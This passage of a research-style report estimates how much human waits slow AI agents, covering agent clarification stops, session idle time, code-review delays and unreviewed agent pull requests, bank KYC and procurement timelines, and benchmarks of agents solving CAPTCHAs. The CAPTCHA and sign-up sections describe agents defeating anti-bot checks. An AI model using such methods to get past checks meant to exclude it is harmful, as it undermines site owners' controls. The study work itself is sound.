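- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%)

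Only the last two, 23% of the total, clearly concern access or authority. Greater ability would not give an agent a password it isn't supposed to have, for example. The rest mostly concern information or preferences, and a more capable agent might settle some of them by itself, such as by trying both approaches and comparing the results.

These are shares of stops, so they don't show how often an agent stops. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured that in *SWE-chat*. In almost 18,000 coding sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it.

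The difference may come partly from the samples. The developers in SWE-chat were early users of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool's own code repository. The difference may also come from how questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a function that presents the user with options, which would miss a question that Claude writes at the end of its answer.

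The two studies together give a rough estimate of how often coding agents stop for access or approval. If Claude asks something in 3% of turns, and 23% of its stops concern credentials or approval, it stops for these reasons in about 0.7% of turns, or one in 145. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns, so roughly one session in 36 would include such a stop. The true figure is probably higher, because questions are more common in Anthropic's own data than in SWE-chat and the estimate leaves out the routine prompts to approve individual actions.

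Much more often, the agent stops because it has finished what the user asked and needs another instruction. In Anthropic's June study, each instruction led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. When the person knew the subject well, Claude took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for a novice. Clearer instructions may therefore reduce waits as much as a better model would.

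Outside coding, agents may need even more input. *PersonaForge* (2026) covers sessions that include data analysis, system administration, writing and information retrieval. In 76% of them, the user wrote at least twice, and the median was ten messages. Few people seem to give an agent everything it needs at the start.

### Newer figures on run length

Two newer datasets measure how long agents now work without people. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from companies up to late April 2026, found that one run in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. The equivalent figure in SWE-chat, which covers data up to September 2026, is 55 minutes.

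| Source | Latest data | Median run | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | early 2026 | 45 seconds | over 45 minutes (January) |
| Jellyfish Research | April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The figures come from different users and use different definitions, so they don't show a trend. Jellyfish counts every run as at least one minute, so its median could hide much shorter runs. Its longest runs include a lot of idle time. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another did little except check on something every ten minutes.

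Still, none of the medians exceeds a minute, although time horizons grew severalfold over the same period. Anthropic concludes from its own data that models could handle more independence than people give them. That is plausible, but short runs are weak evidence for it, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, in Anthropic's case by design. Agents that run without a user present account for a substantial share of use and may run for much longer.

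### How long the agent then waits

Anthropic's February study measured how long Claude works before it stops, but not how long it then waits for a reply. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured those waits in *TraceLab*. They collected about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers, mostly doing research work, between September 2025 and June 2026. For each session, they added up the time the model spent generating text, the time its tools spent running, and the time before the user's next message.

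The median gap before a user's message was 1.4 minutes. One gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted more than 13.9 hours, which is long enough to include a night. The mean was 46.7 minutes, 33 times the median. These figures imply that the slowest tenth of the gaps made up at least 80% of the total wait for users. Reply times in coding sessions are therefore lopsided in the same way as those in email, although the typical reply comes much sooner.

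Across all sessions, these gaps took up 92.3% of the time, the model's own work 3.3%, and its tools 4.8%. If nothing else changed, an infinitely fast agent would make the sessions only 1.08 times as fast. But some users left a session open for days, so Zhu and colleagues also counted every gap longer than an hour as one hour. This reduced the gaps' share to 64.3%, which would raise the maximum speedup to about 1.6 times. Anthropic's figure of around 80% idle time, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, falls between the two shares.

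Even the lower share overstates how much people delay agents, because Zhu and colleagues counted all the time before the user's next message. The user might have been reading or testing the agent's work, or doing something else after the agent had finished everything they wanted. Only some of the gaps began with a question that the agent needed answered before it could continue. More than half of the sessions had no gap, because the user gave only one instruction.

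The same logs provide limited evidence of how much approvals of individual actions delay agents. For about 253,000 of Codex's tool calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the total time a call took with the time the tool was running. The difference was 0.13 seconds at the median, 1.1 seconds on average and 10 seconds at the 99th percentile. They suspect that the longest delays came from commands that needed approval. Even if approvals caused all of the difference, they would have added about a second per action on average. Users who had switched on automatic approval or were watching the screen would be expected to produce delays this short, so the figures are weak evidence about users who had walked away.

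A person who runs many agents at once can't watch them all. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, describes running a company with between five and twenty agents, each of which works for a couple of minutes and then needs a decision. Danjou borrows a formula from research on operators who control several robots:

fan-out = neglect tolerance / interaction time

*Fan-out* is the number of agents one person can keep busy, *neglect tolerance* is how long an agent can do useful work without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the person needs to deal with it when it stops. If an agent works for two minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is four. With twenty such agents, the person would reach each one every ten minutes, and each would spend seven and a half of those minutes waiting. Making the agents twice as fast would reduce the fan-out to two, and the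 person would still handle the same number of decisions per hour. Danjou reports managing about six agents on a good day and struggling with fifteen. This is one manager's experience, but it shows how waits can grow even when the person answers without a pause.

All of these records concern the person using the agent, who chose to start the task, usually wants the result and is often at the keyboard. A colleague in another department has none of those reasons to reply quickly, so the email figures are probably a better guide to how long a colleague would take. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), people who had deployed agents estimated that an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to someone on the team. That implies the team member would take more than 50 minutes, but the estimate doesn't separate the work from the wait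 before it began.

None of these studies timed how long a third person took to answer an agent's request for a password or a payment. The email studies covered only people writing to each other, so it is also unclear whether people answer an agent as readily as they answer a colleague. Code review is better documented because software projects routinely record when an agent submits a change and when someone responds.

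## Does code review hold back coding agents?

Code review can delay an agent's work by most of a day when a second person has to approve it. But many software projects accept agents' changes with little or no review, and then the delay almost disappears. Studies that include the two cases in different proportions have reached opposite conclusions about whether agents' code is accepted faster or slower than people's.

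A coding agent usually submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared codebase that others can review before someone merges it into the main version. Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where software projects store their code, because it records when each step happened.

### The clocks in a pull request

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) divides the process into five stages:

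- coding time, from the first saved change until the pull request opens
- pickup time, from then until someone starts reviewing it
- approve time, from the first comment to the first approval
- merge time, from the first approval to the merge
- deploy time, from the merge to the release

LinearB, which sells tools for measuring and automating software development, adds approve time and merge time to get review time. Most academic studies take a single measurement, from opening to merge. They often call it "time to merge", although it includes the wait for a reviewer, which LinearB's merge time leaves out.

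Automated tests usually run while a pull request is open, and a project can require them to pass before the merge. A pull request can also need another approval if its code changes after the first one. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work with agents at a London financial technology startup. In the last three weeks, about a quarter of the pull requests lost an approval because the code had changed, and nearly all of those were approved again before the merge. In 29 of 106 cases, the change only brought in recent work from the main version, so the more a team merges, the more often its open pull requests may need approving again. One engineer said that repeat approvals of unchanged work took almost no effort, but someone still had to give them.

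### Slower in companies, faster on GitHub

LinearB's data cover 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. The report separates pull requests that an agent wrote and opened from those that developers wrote with or without AI help. The table gives the 75th percentile, which a quarter of pull requests exceed.

| | Agent | Developer with AI help | Developer without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
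| Pickup time | 17.6 hours | 8.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Review time | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Lines changed | 293 | 408 | 157 |

LinearB's best-known finding is that agents' pull requests wait 5.3 times longer for a reviewer, which comes from comparing waits of 17.6 and 3.4 hours. An agent that wrote its change in ten minutes and then waited 17.6 hours would have spent about 1% of the total time working. Teams merged 32.7% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of people's.

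It is uncertain exactly how much more code review delays agents' pull requests than people's. LinearB says on its web page for the report that AI pull requests wait 4.6 times longer, and that reviewers then finish them twice as fast. But in the report itself, reviews of agents' pull requests took about 1.5 times as long as reviews of people's.

LinearB also has a commercial interest in the result. Pearson, in *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, blames the wait on overloaded reviewers and recommends LinearB's automated reviews. But a shortage of reviewers alone would delay everyone's work, and three quarters of the pull requests written without AI had a reviewer within 3.4 hours. It seems more likely that reviewers give agents' work lower priority, as in Barabási's model of email replies. LinearB's report suggests several reasons: often nobody is pushing for the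 merge, companies give agents minor tasks, and reviewers find the changes large and hard to trust. Making one person responsible for each pull request from an agent might then shorten the wait without adding reviewers.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that agents' changes to public GitHub projects got through review faster than people's (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 2026). They studied more than 2.5 million pull requests across 2,860 projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. Each project had at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. The researchers identified agents by their account names, branch names and labels in the code's history.

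In May 2025, the median time from opening to merge was about 20 minutes for agents and 5 hours for people. By early 2026, it had risen to between 2 and 3 hours for agents and about 8 hours for people. Agents had gone from being more than ten times as fast as people to about three times as fast.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, also found that agents' changes merged sooner, but called the difference negligible. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, drawing equal numbers from the same projects and periods. All came from Python projects with more than 100 stars, and the data ended in November 2025.

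They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen pull request from an agent took longer than one from a person, minus the probability that it took less time. The result was −0.146, just below in size the usual cutoff of 0.147 for a negligible effect. Ignoring ties, the agent's pull request was faster in about 57% of pairs. The effect was slightly larger, and counted as small, for Copilot and Codex, the coding agents of GitHub and OpenAI. There was no significant difference for Claude Code.

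Because merge times range from minutes to weeks, two groups can have very different medians and still have a negligible Cliff's delta. Suppose people's merge times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 5 hours and two thirds of the values between 15 minutes and four days. If agents' times had the same spread but a median of 2.3 hours, Cliff's delta would still be negligible, at about −0.146. The two GitHub studies' findings are therefore closer than "several times faster" and "negligible" make them sound.

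### How both results can be true

The larger conflict, between LinearB and the GitHub studies, can arise even within one set of pull requests. Suppose agents open 100 in a month:

- The developers who started the agents merge 60 after five minutes, without a review.
- Another 20 wait 18 hours for a reviewer, who takes 6 hours.
- Nobody ever merges the other 20.

People also open 100 pull requests, and each waits 3 hours for a reviewer and merges 7 hours after it is opened. Among merged pull requests, the agents' median time from opening to merge is five minutes, so agents look 84 times faster than people. But among those that a reviewer picks up, the agents' pull requests wait six times as long for review as people's do.

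Real merge times show a similar split between pull requests with and without review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment, while those with at least one took a median of 2.2 hours. Even that second group includes some where only a bot had commented. Six minutes leaves little time for a second person to notice a change, read it and approve it. The developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, but GitHub would not record that.

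Studies of time to merge also leave out unmerged pull requests. In LinearB's data, more than two thirds of agents' pull requests were still unmerged after 30 days. If the median covered all pull requests, it would be longer than 30 days for agents and shorter for people.

Projects in the public datasets merge a far larger share of agents' pull requests, though the share varies by agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects, of which 71.5% were merged and 6.9% were still open. Projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests and took a median of less than an hour to merge or reject them, compared with 43% and 13 hours for Copilot's. Codex wrote almost two thirds of the agents' pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, so results for "agents" on GitHub may largely reflect how people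 use Codex. LinearB's breakdown by tool covers only Copilot and Devin, Cognition's agent.

Some pull requests from coding agents are rejected because the agent failed, and others for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had been closed for workflow reasons, and the rest showed no clear reason.

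*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examines 326 unmerged bug fixes. In 9.2% the pull request had gone idle, in 5.5% reviewers had started but not finished, and in 4.6% nobody had reviewed it. Together, these make up almost a fifth of the sample. In another 22.1%, a different pull request had already solved the problem. Faster review might have led to some of these being merged, but the study doesn't show how many.

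A project's rules probably matter as much as its reviewers' speed. At first, administrators at Manji's startup could merge without a second person's approval, and most merges had none. The median pull request took one hour from opening to merge. After the company started enforcing its approval rule, the median rose to 21.7 hours, while weekly merges rose from 45 to 129. Manji treats these figures only as context, because in the same weeks the company also changed its testing, began merging changes one at a time and cleared a backlog. They still show that a team can finish more changes even when each one takes much longer.

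### Who reviews agents' changes?

Agents' changes could be merged quickly because reviewers work fast or because nobody reviews them. Agarwal and colleagues, who have the most detailed data on this, found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of around 14% for people's pull requests. Agents' merge times rose from minutes to hours over the same period, as one would expect if people had begun to check changes they previously merged without review.

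Projects seemed to choose what to review based on risk. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring changes (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14%.

The fall to 12% counts all pull requests together, so the busiest projects have the most influence. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the shares for each project over the whole period and averaged them, which gives small projects as much weight as large ones:

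| Who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Here, "the author" of an agent's pull request means the developer who invoked the agent. If the agent counts as the author instead, that developer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes received an independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the share for agents drops to 25.4%, below the share for people.

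Neither definition fits every case. A developer who gives an agent a one-line instruction and later reads the result without preconceptions is close to an independent reviewer, unlike one who directed every step. GitHub's records don't show which of these happened.

The choice of average can also change the conclusion. According to the table, only about a quarter of agents' changes involved anyone besides the developer. But the researchers also took only the changes that had received some human review and grouped them by project and month. In about half of these groups, someone besides the developer had checked every change. Independent review seems rare by the first measure but routine in many projects by the second.

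More reviews don't necessarily mean more careful ones. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code over time and commented less. Both trends could be real if projects review a larger share of agents' changes but spend less effort on each.

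Agarwal and colleagues could not explain these patterns from GitHub's records, so they examined what developers write about code review. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used AI models to label the arguments in a random sample of 3,100. They then used these labels to map, largely by hand, 67 relationships between 26 factors, such as the number of changes awaiting review and how closely reviewers read them.

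In this account, as the amount of code grows, people either spend more of their day reviewing or read less closely. Code that looks polished can get faster approval because reviewers are less wary of it. Shallow reviews also leave people understanding the codebase less well, which makes later reviews harder. Requiring a person to review every change adds to delays, while reserving human review for risky changes can shorten them. The researchers conclude that the effect of agents on software depends on how a team organises its reviews and how skilled its reviewers are.

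This theory is built from opinions. Some of the articles came from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written others. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory's relationships as claims for later studies to test.

### Did review slow Anthropic down?

Anthropic's engineers now produce far more code than people can read. According to *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Kwa used this increase to estimate the gain in research output. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four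 times as much.

Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share higher, at 90% or more, but their estimate also counts scripts and experimental code. In October 2026, Manji cited another company figure of more than 30,000 merged changes a day, or about 20 a minute around the clock.

People cannot be reading all this code as closely as before. An engineer who spent one hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to review eight times as much code with the same attention.

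In response, Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Manji reports, citing Anthropic, that the company's engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line. Anthropic has also moved automated testing to after the merge but before release, so tests can still delay a release but no longer delay the merge.

Human code review did slow Anthropic for a time. In June the company described it as a new bottleneck that appeared as the volume of code grew. Anthropic doesn't publish how long changes wait for review, so the size of the delay is unknown. But output per engineer could not have grown so much if human review had remained a fixed limit. People probably began reading a smaller share of the code, while Claude read more of it.

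An automated reviewer may not speed up merging if a person still has to approve the change. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed. At any given moment, they were about 4% more likely to be merged than those without a Copilot review. When a bot had written the pull request, however, the chance was 21.5% lower. Projects may use Copilot on different kinds of changes, so its reviews may not have caused these differences. According to Manji, Copilot can now give approvals that count towards the number a project requires, which could remove the wait for a person.

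It is less clear how much checking Anthropic has lost. The company ran its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. The reviewer can therefore catch some bugs that the checks in use at the time missed. But because the test included only bugs those checks had missed, it doesn't show how many of the bugs that people used to catch would now get through.

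One of the two engineers at Manji's startup lets agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and then checks their findings. Both engineers said that their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. In one case the automated tests had passed, but when the engineer ran one of them five times, it failed three times. The author fixed the problem before the merge.

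## How long do identity checks, account approvals and purchases take?

Two of Britain's largest banks open almost every personal account within a day, but opening a business account takes four days to a month on average, depending on the bank. Large corporate clients and public contracts often take longer. Outside institutions can therefore delay an agent for much longer than a code reviewer usually does. The official bank figures start counting when an application is complete, so an agent that filled in every form instantly would still wait that long.

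### The steps of a KYC check

Before opening an account, a bank has to establish who the customer is and what risk they pose. These *know your customer* (KYC) checks help to keep out fraudsters, money launderers and people under sanctions. The details vary, but a check typically has six steps:

1. The applicant enters a name, date of birth and address, and software compares them with credit records and other databases. This takes seconds.
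2. The applicant photographs a passport or similar document and then their own face. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the two faces, usually within minutes.
3. Software searches for the name on lists of people and organisations under sanctions. This takes seconds unless the name resembles one on a list, in which case someone has to look into it.
4. If the customer is a company, the bank identifies its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. This can take minutes or weeks.
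5. The bank gives the customer a risk rating, based on factors such as country, line of business and expected payments. Software can do this in seconds, but a high rating leads to more questions.
6. A member of staff reviews whatever the software couldn't settle and may ask for more documents. This can take days or weeks.

An agent could supply most of the information, but the second step needs a person with a passport and a camera. An agent opening an account for a company has to ask a director to complete this step, and the director may take longer to reply than the software takes to check the photos.

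The fourth step is simple when one person owns all the shares, because the company register usually names them. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network explains that it is harder when the shareholder is another company, because the bank has to find out who owns that one too. Someone who wants to stay hidden can add several layers of offshore companies and trusts.

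*Access to banking*, a Better Business Finance guide for UK firms, estimates that a bank's identity, security and credit checks usually take 10 working days once the bank has the necessary information. The checks can take longer if the company has owners, directors or investors abroad, because the bank has to make enquiries there, often through a local solicitor or accountant.

US banks used to have to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opened another account. In February 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, dropped that requirement. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), banks must still check ownership when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on what the bank was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. An agent working for an existing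 customer may therefore get a second account sooner, but the change doesn't speed up a new company's first account.

### Personal and business accounts

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, requires banks to publish how quickly they open current accounts. Personal accounts usually open quickly. Lloyds Bank's *Service Quality Information for personal current accounts* shows 100% opened on the same day, and NatWest's *FCA Service Measures* (2026) gives one day for 99% of personal customers. But Bank of Ireland UK's *Financial Conduct Authority* disclosure, with figures from around the end of 2023, gives an average of six days for personal accounts and 63 days to open 99% of them.

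Businesses wait longer. The table below uses Lloyds Bank's *Service Quality Information for business current accounts* and Santander's *Service quality information*, both updated after September 2026. It also uses NatWest's *FCA Service Measures* (2026) for business customers and the equivalent figures from Ulster Bank, which is in the same group as NatWest.

| Bank | Business accounts opened the same day | Average time | Time to open 99% |
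|---|---|---|---|
| Santander | 25% | 4 days | 31 days |
| Lloyds | 47% | 6 days | 65 days |
| NatWest | 0% | 23 days | 125 days |
| Ulster Bank | 0% | 30 days | 152 days |

Average times combine quick and slow cases. Lloyds takes six days on average to open a business account, but it opens 47% on the same day, so the rest take about 11 days on average. This may be because software approves the simple applications and people review the others, but Lloyds doesn't say how it decides.

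These are also close to best-case figures. Under the FCA's *BCOBS 7.3 Account opening information* (2018), a bank that publishes a list of required documents can measure the time from when it has received all of them, and can exclude customers from whom it needed anything extra. The figures cover only accounts that the bank eventually opened, so they leave out applicants it turned down, just as studies of merged pull requests leave out those that were never merged.

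However, the rule makes the figures more useful for judging agents. If the clock starts only once the bank has everything it asked for, missing documents can't explain a 23-day average. Most of that time must come from the bank's own checks and queues, which better paperwork would do little to shorten.

Having an account number also isn't enough, because the company may at first only be able to receive money. An agent would normally need online access to make payments itself, which takes another five days on average for Lloyds' business customers and another 16 for NatWest's. Including the time to open the account, the averages add up to about 11 days at Lloyds and 39 at NatWest. NatWest takes 320 days to get 99% of customers online, but its measure depends on the customer registering biometric data in the bank's app or requesting a card reader, so some of the slowest cases may be customers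 who put this off.

Newer banks can be much faster. Monzo advertises that it opens more than 90% of business accounts on the same day, though its eligibility rules may exclude some of the companies that take other banks longest to check. UK government guidance, *Opening a UK business bank account*, suggests using a digital account temporarily while applying for a full one. The company can then start trading before the slower check is complete, though it may lack some services until then.

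### Large corporate clients

Most figures for larger companies come from vendors. Chartis' *Keeping good company* cites an estimate by Encompass, which sells KYC software, that banks take 90 to 120 days to accept a corporate client, including 51 hours of manual work. With eight-hour working days, 90 to 120 calendar days contain roughly 510 to 690 working hours, so if the estimate is right, people work on the application for only 7% to 10% of that time. For the rest, it is presumably waiting for a document, a decision or someone's attention.

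Other estimates vary widely. *Winning corporate clients with great onboarding*, by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises banks, puts the average at up to 100 days, depending on the country and services involved. FinTech Global's *70% of banks lose clients due to slow onboarding* describes a survey by Fenergo, another software vendor, in which UK corporate banks often took more than six weeks. Retail Banker International reports that opening a business account in the US and UK takes an average of 41 days, based on a survey that also appears to come from a vendor.

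These companies benefit if banks believe their checks are too slow. But they may also be measuring something different from the FCA, such as the time from a client's first enquiry, including any weeks spent collecting documents. The 41-day figure is higher than any average in the table, but close to NatWest's 39 days with online access included.

### Registering a company

A business account usually requires a registered company, and registering one can be much faster than opening the account. Knobel says that founders can register a company in Estonia in under two hours. EU law requires member states to offer online registration, at least for private limited companies. Times elsewhere depend on the country and on whether the founders apply online or on paper.

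If registration takes two hours and opening a bank account takes six days, registration accounts for just over 1% of the total time. Making registration instant would hardly help an agent that also needs the account.

Company registration still requires a legal person. The UK form asks for the name and address of every initial shareholder, and Knobel points out that an AI agent has no formal way to get an official name or address. A person or an existing company therefore has to become the shareholder, even if the agent prepares all the paperwork. Finding someone willing to do that could take far longer than the registration itself.

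### Cloud accounts and AI chips

Opening an account with a large cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, usually takes minutes. The customer provides an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and can rent ordinary computers soon afterwards.

Powerful AI chips are harder to get. Providers give each account *quotas*, which limit how much of each resource it can use, and a new account's quota for these chips is often zero or close to it. The customer has to ask for more, typically naming the type of chip, the number and the region. Software may approve a small increase, but a larger request may go to the provider's staff, who can grant part of it or refuse. The wait depends on the provider, the size of the request and the account's history, and an agent with a new account has little history to support its request.

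A quota sets an upper limit but doesn't reserve any chips, so a customer with approval may still find none available. Faster approvals wouldn't remove that delay, because it comes from a shortage of hardware. A company that wants thousands of chips for months will usually negotiate a contract with the provider, which adds the delays of a large purchase. Some governments have also considered requiring cloud providers to do KYC checks, which would add another approval step.

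### Budget approvals, contracts and payment

When a company buys from a new supplier, several departments may have to agree:

- The budget holder decides whether the purchase is worth the money.
- The security team sends the supplier a questionnaire about how it protects data, then reviews the answers.
- Lawyers for the two companies agree on a contract.
- The finance department registers the supplier for payment, after checking its tax details and bank account.

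The company can then issue a purchase order, which commits it to buying. Many companies let employees make small purchases with a company card and skip most of these steps, so how long a purchase takes can depend more on its size than on its urgency.

An agent could draft the request, complete the supplier's questionnaire and compare the contract with earlier ones in under an hour. But suppose that budget approval takes 2 working days, the security review 5, the legal review 8 and supplier registration 3. One after another, they take 18 working days, or more than three and a half weeks. If the last three start together once the budget is approved, the total falls to 10 working days, though the legal work is wasted if the security team then rejects the supplier.

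These times are invented for illustration. Companies don't usually publish how long their purchases take, so there is no private equivalent of the FCA's figures. The vendors' estimates for banks measure how long a bank takes to accept a client, which is a different process.

Payment terms also add delay, since a supplier may have to give its customer 30 days to pay an invoice. This rarely holds up an agent that is buying, because the service can usually start before the payment arrives, but an agent that is selling has to wait for the money for a period set by the contract.

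Governments publish more about their purchases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied how long the Department of Defense takes to award a contract after asking for offers. *Defense Contracts* (2024) calls this the *procurement administrative lead time*. For contracts and orders worth more than $250,000, the median fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 days in 2022, according to Federal News Network's report on the audit.

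For contracts above $50 million, the median time instead rose by 70 days over the same four years. An earlier GAO audit, described by Edwards (2018), in *GAO*, found times ranging from less than 30 days to at least four years. During this time, bidders prepare their offers, and officials evaluate them and negotiate. Once a supplier's agent has submitted its offer, it spends the remaining time waiting.

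These figures cover only defence contracts, and they leave out the earlier weeks or months in which officials decide what they need, find the money and write the request for offers. GAO found that Department of Defense officials did not regularly monitor lead times across the department, and that the system for tracking the largest purchases had gaps in its data. The department has since started reviewing lead times quarterly and no longer requires staff to use that system.

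### Can agents pass CAPTCHAs?

Agents may get stuck at a website's sign-up form, before any of these checks begin. Many sites use a *CAPTCHA*, a test meant to tell people from programs. Agents have become much better at solving the older kinds, so failures from even a year or two ago are a poor guide to what they can do now.

In 2025, researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence tested agents on 20 types of CAPTCHA. The best agent solved 40%, compared with 93.3% for people (*CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents*, 2025). They began the project when a shopping agent they were building kept getting stuck at login and checkout, where it would fail the CAPTCHA, refresh the page and fail again.

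By early 2026, some of the same researchers found that newer models could solve several widely used types of CAPTCHA. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that involved selecting an animal and 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the user swaps two pictures to complete a row. Such puzzles break down into short steps that an agent can check one at a time.

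In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a more demanding test with ten types of CAPTCHA, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in order. It then made the test harder in three ways: by adding distracting content to the page, making the puzzles more difficult, and checking how the agent had reached its answer. In the last version, the agent had to move a slider to the right position, and its recorded actions had to be consistent with someone dragging it there.

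| Version of the test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Distracting page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder puzzles | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Solving process also checked | 24% | 45% | 26% |

The rows don't cover exactly the same puzzles, because only five types had a harder version and eight had a check on the process. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% on those eight types when only the answer counted, so the process check caused most of its fall to 24%. Its success with sliders dropped from 98% to 10%. The agent could usually work out where the slider should go but rarely moved it there in a way that passed the check.

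Agents can also try again. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates how success on one attempt translates into success within three. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, three attempts raise a 45% chance of success to 83%, and a 24% chance to 56%. A CAPTCHA that stops an agent more than half the time may therefore delay it by only a few minutes. But repeated attempts help less if the agent keeps making the same mistake, and a website may block a visitor who fails repeatedly. *COGNITION* also found that two types of CAPTCHA, counting dice and matching rotated images, remained effectively unsolvable.

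Website owners can respond with new puzzles. Liu and colleagues designed 27 types that require skills such as tracking moving objects, judging shadows and remembering what an earlier image showed. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in an average of 31 seconds. The best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and the whole run cost about $3,100. Some agents spent 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle.

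The gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if people solved more than 90% of a pilot sample and a Gemini model solved less than 30%. The low scores show that such puzzles can be made, but they don't show how well agents do on the puzzles websites use today. The 5.9% average combines 20 types that GPT-5.2 never solved with seven on which it scored 20% or 40%. Repeated attempts might get it past one of those seven, but probably not past any of the 20 it never solved.

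None of these studies covers the newest models, and neither *HLL* nor the new puzzles reproduce everything a commercial service can check. Some services score a visitor's behaviour and browser instead of showing a puzzle, so an agent can fail even if it could solve any puzzle they might set. Better reasoning alone wouldn't solve that problem, or give the agent a phone to receive a code by text message.

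Any of these tests interrupts a person at the keyboard only briefly. If the agent has to ask for help, the delay depends mainly on how soon someone sees the request.

### Two projects that stalled at sign-up

First-hand accounts show how a step that takes minutes can stop a project for days. AI agents wrote two of the most detailed accounts, both undated. Each describes a single case, so neither can show how often such problems occur.

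The first comes from a small publisher whose agents write, check and publish its articles. In Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall*, they describe trying to open accounts with several services in one week:

- GitHub and GitLab asked for the correctly rotated image in a set, which the agents couldn't identify.
- Codeberg, another site for storing code, rejected their email address because it came from a provider on its list of disposable addresses.
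- Neocities, a web host, showed a drag-and-match puzzle that the CAPTCHA-solving services available to the agents didn't support.
- The sign-up test at mail.com, where they hoped to get a more acceptable address, never finished loading.

*COGNITION* likewise found that puzzles with rotated images were still especially hard. But the blocked email address had nothing to do with the agents' abilities, and a person using it would presumably have been refused too. The article now appears on Codeberg's hosting service, so someone eventually got past the block.

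The studio estimates that a person could clear each sign-up in about two minutes. At first, its agents wasted money on repeated attempts. Now they try a couple of times, then leave the task for a person and carry on with other work.

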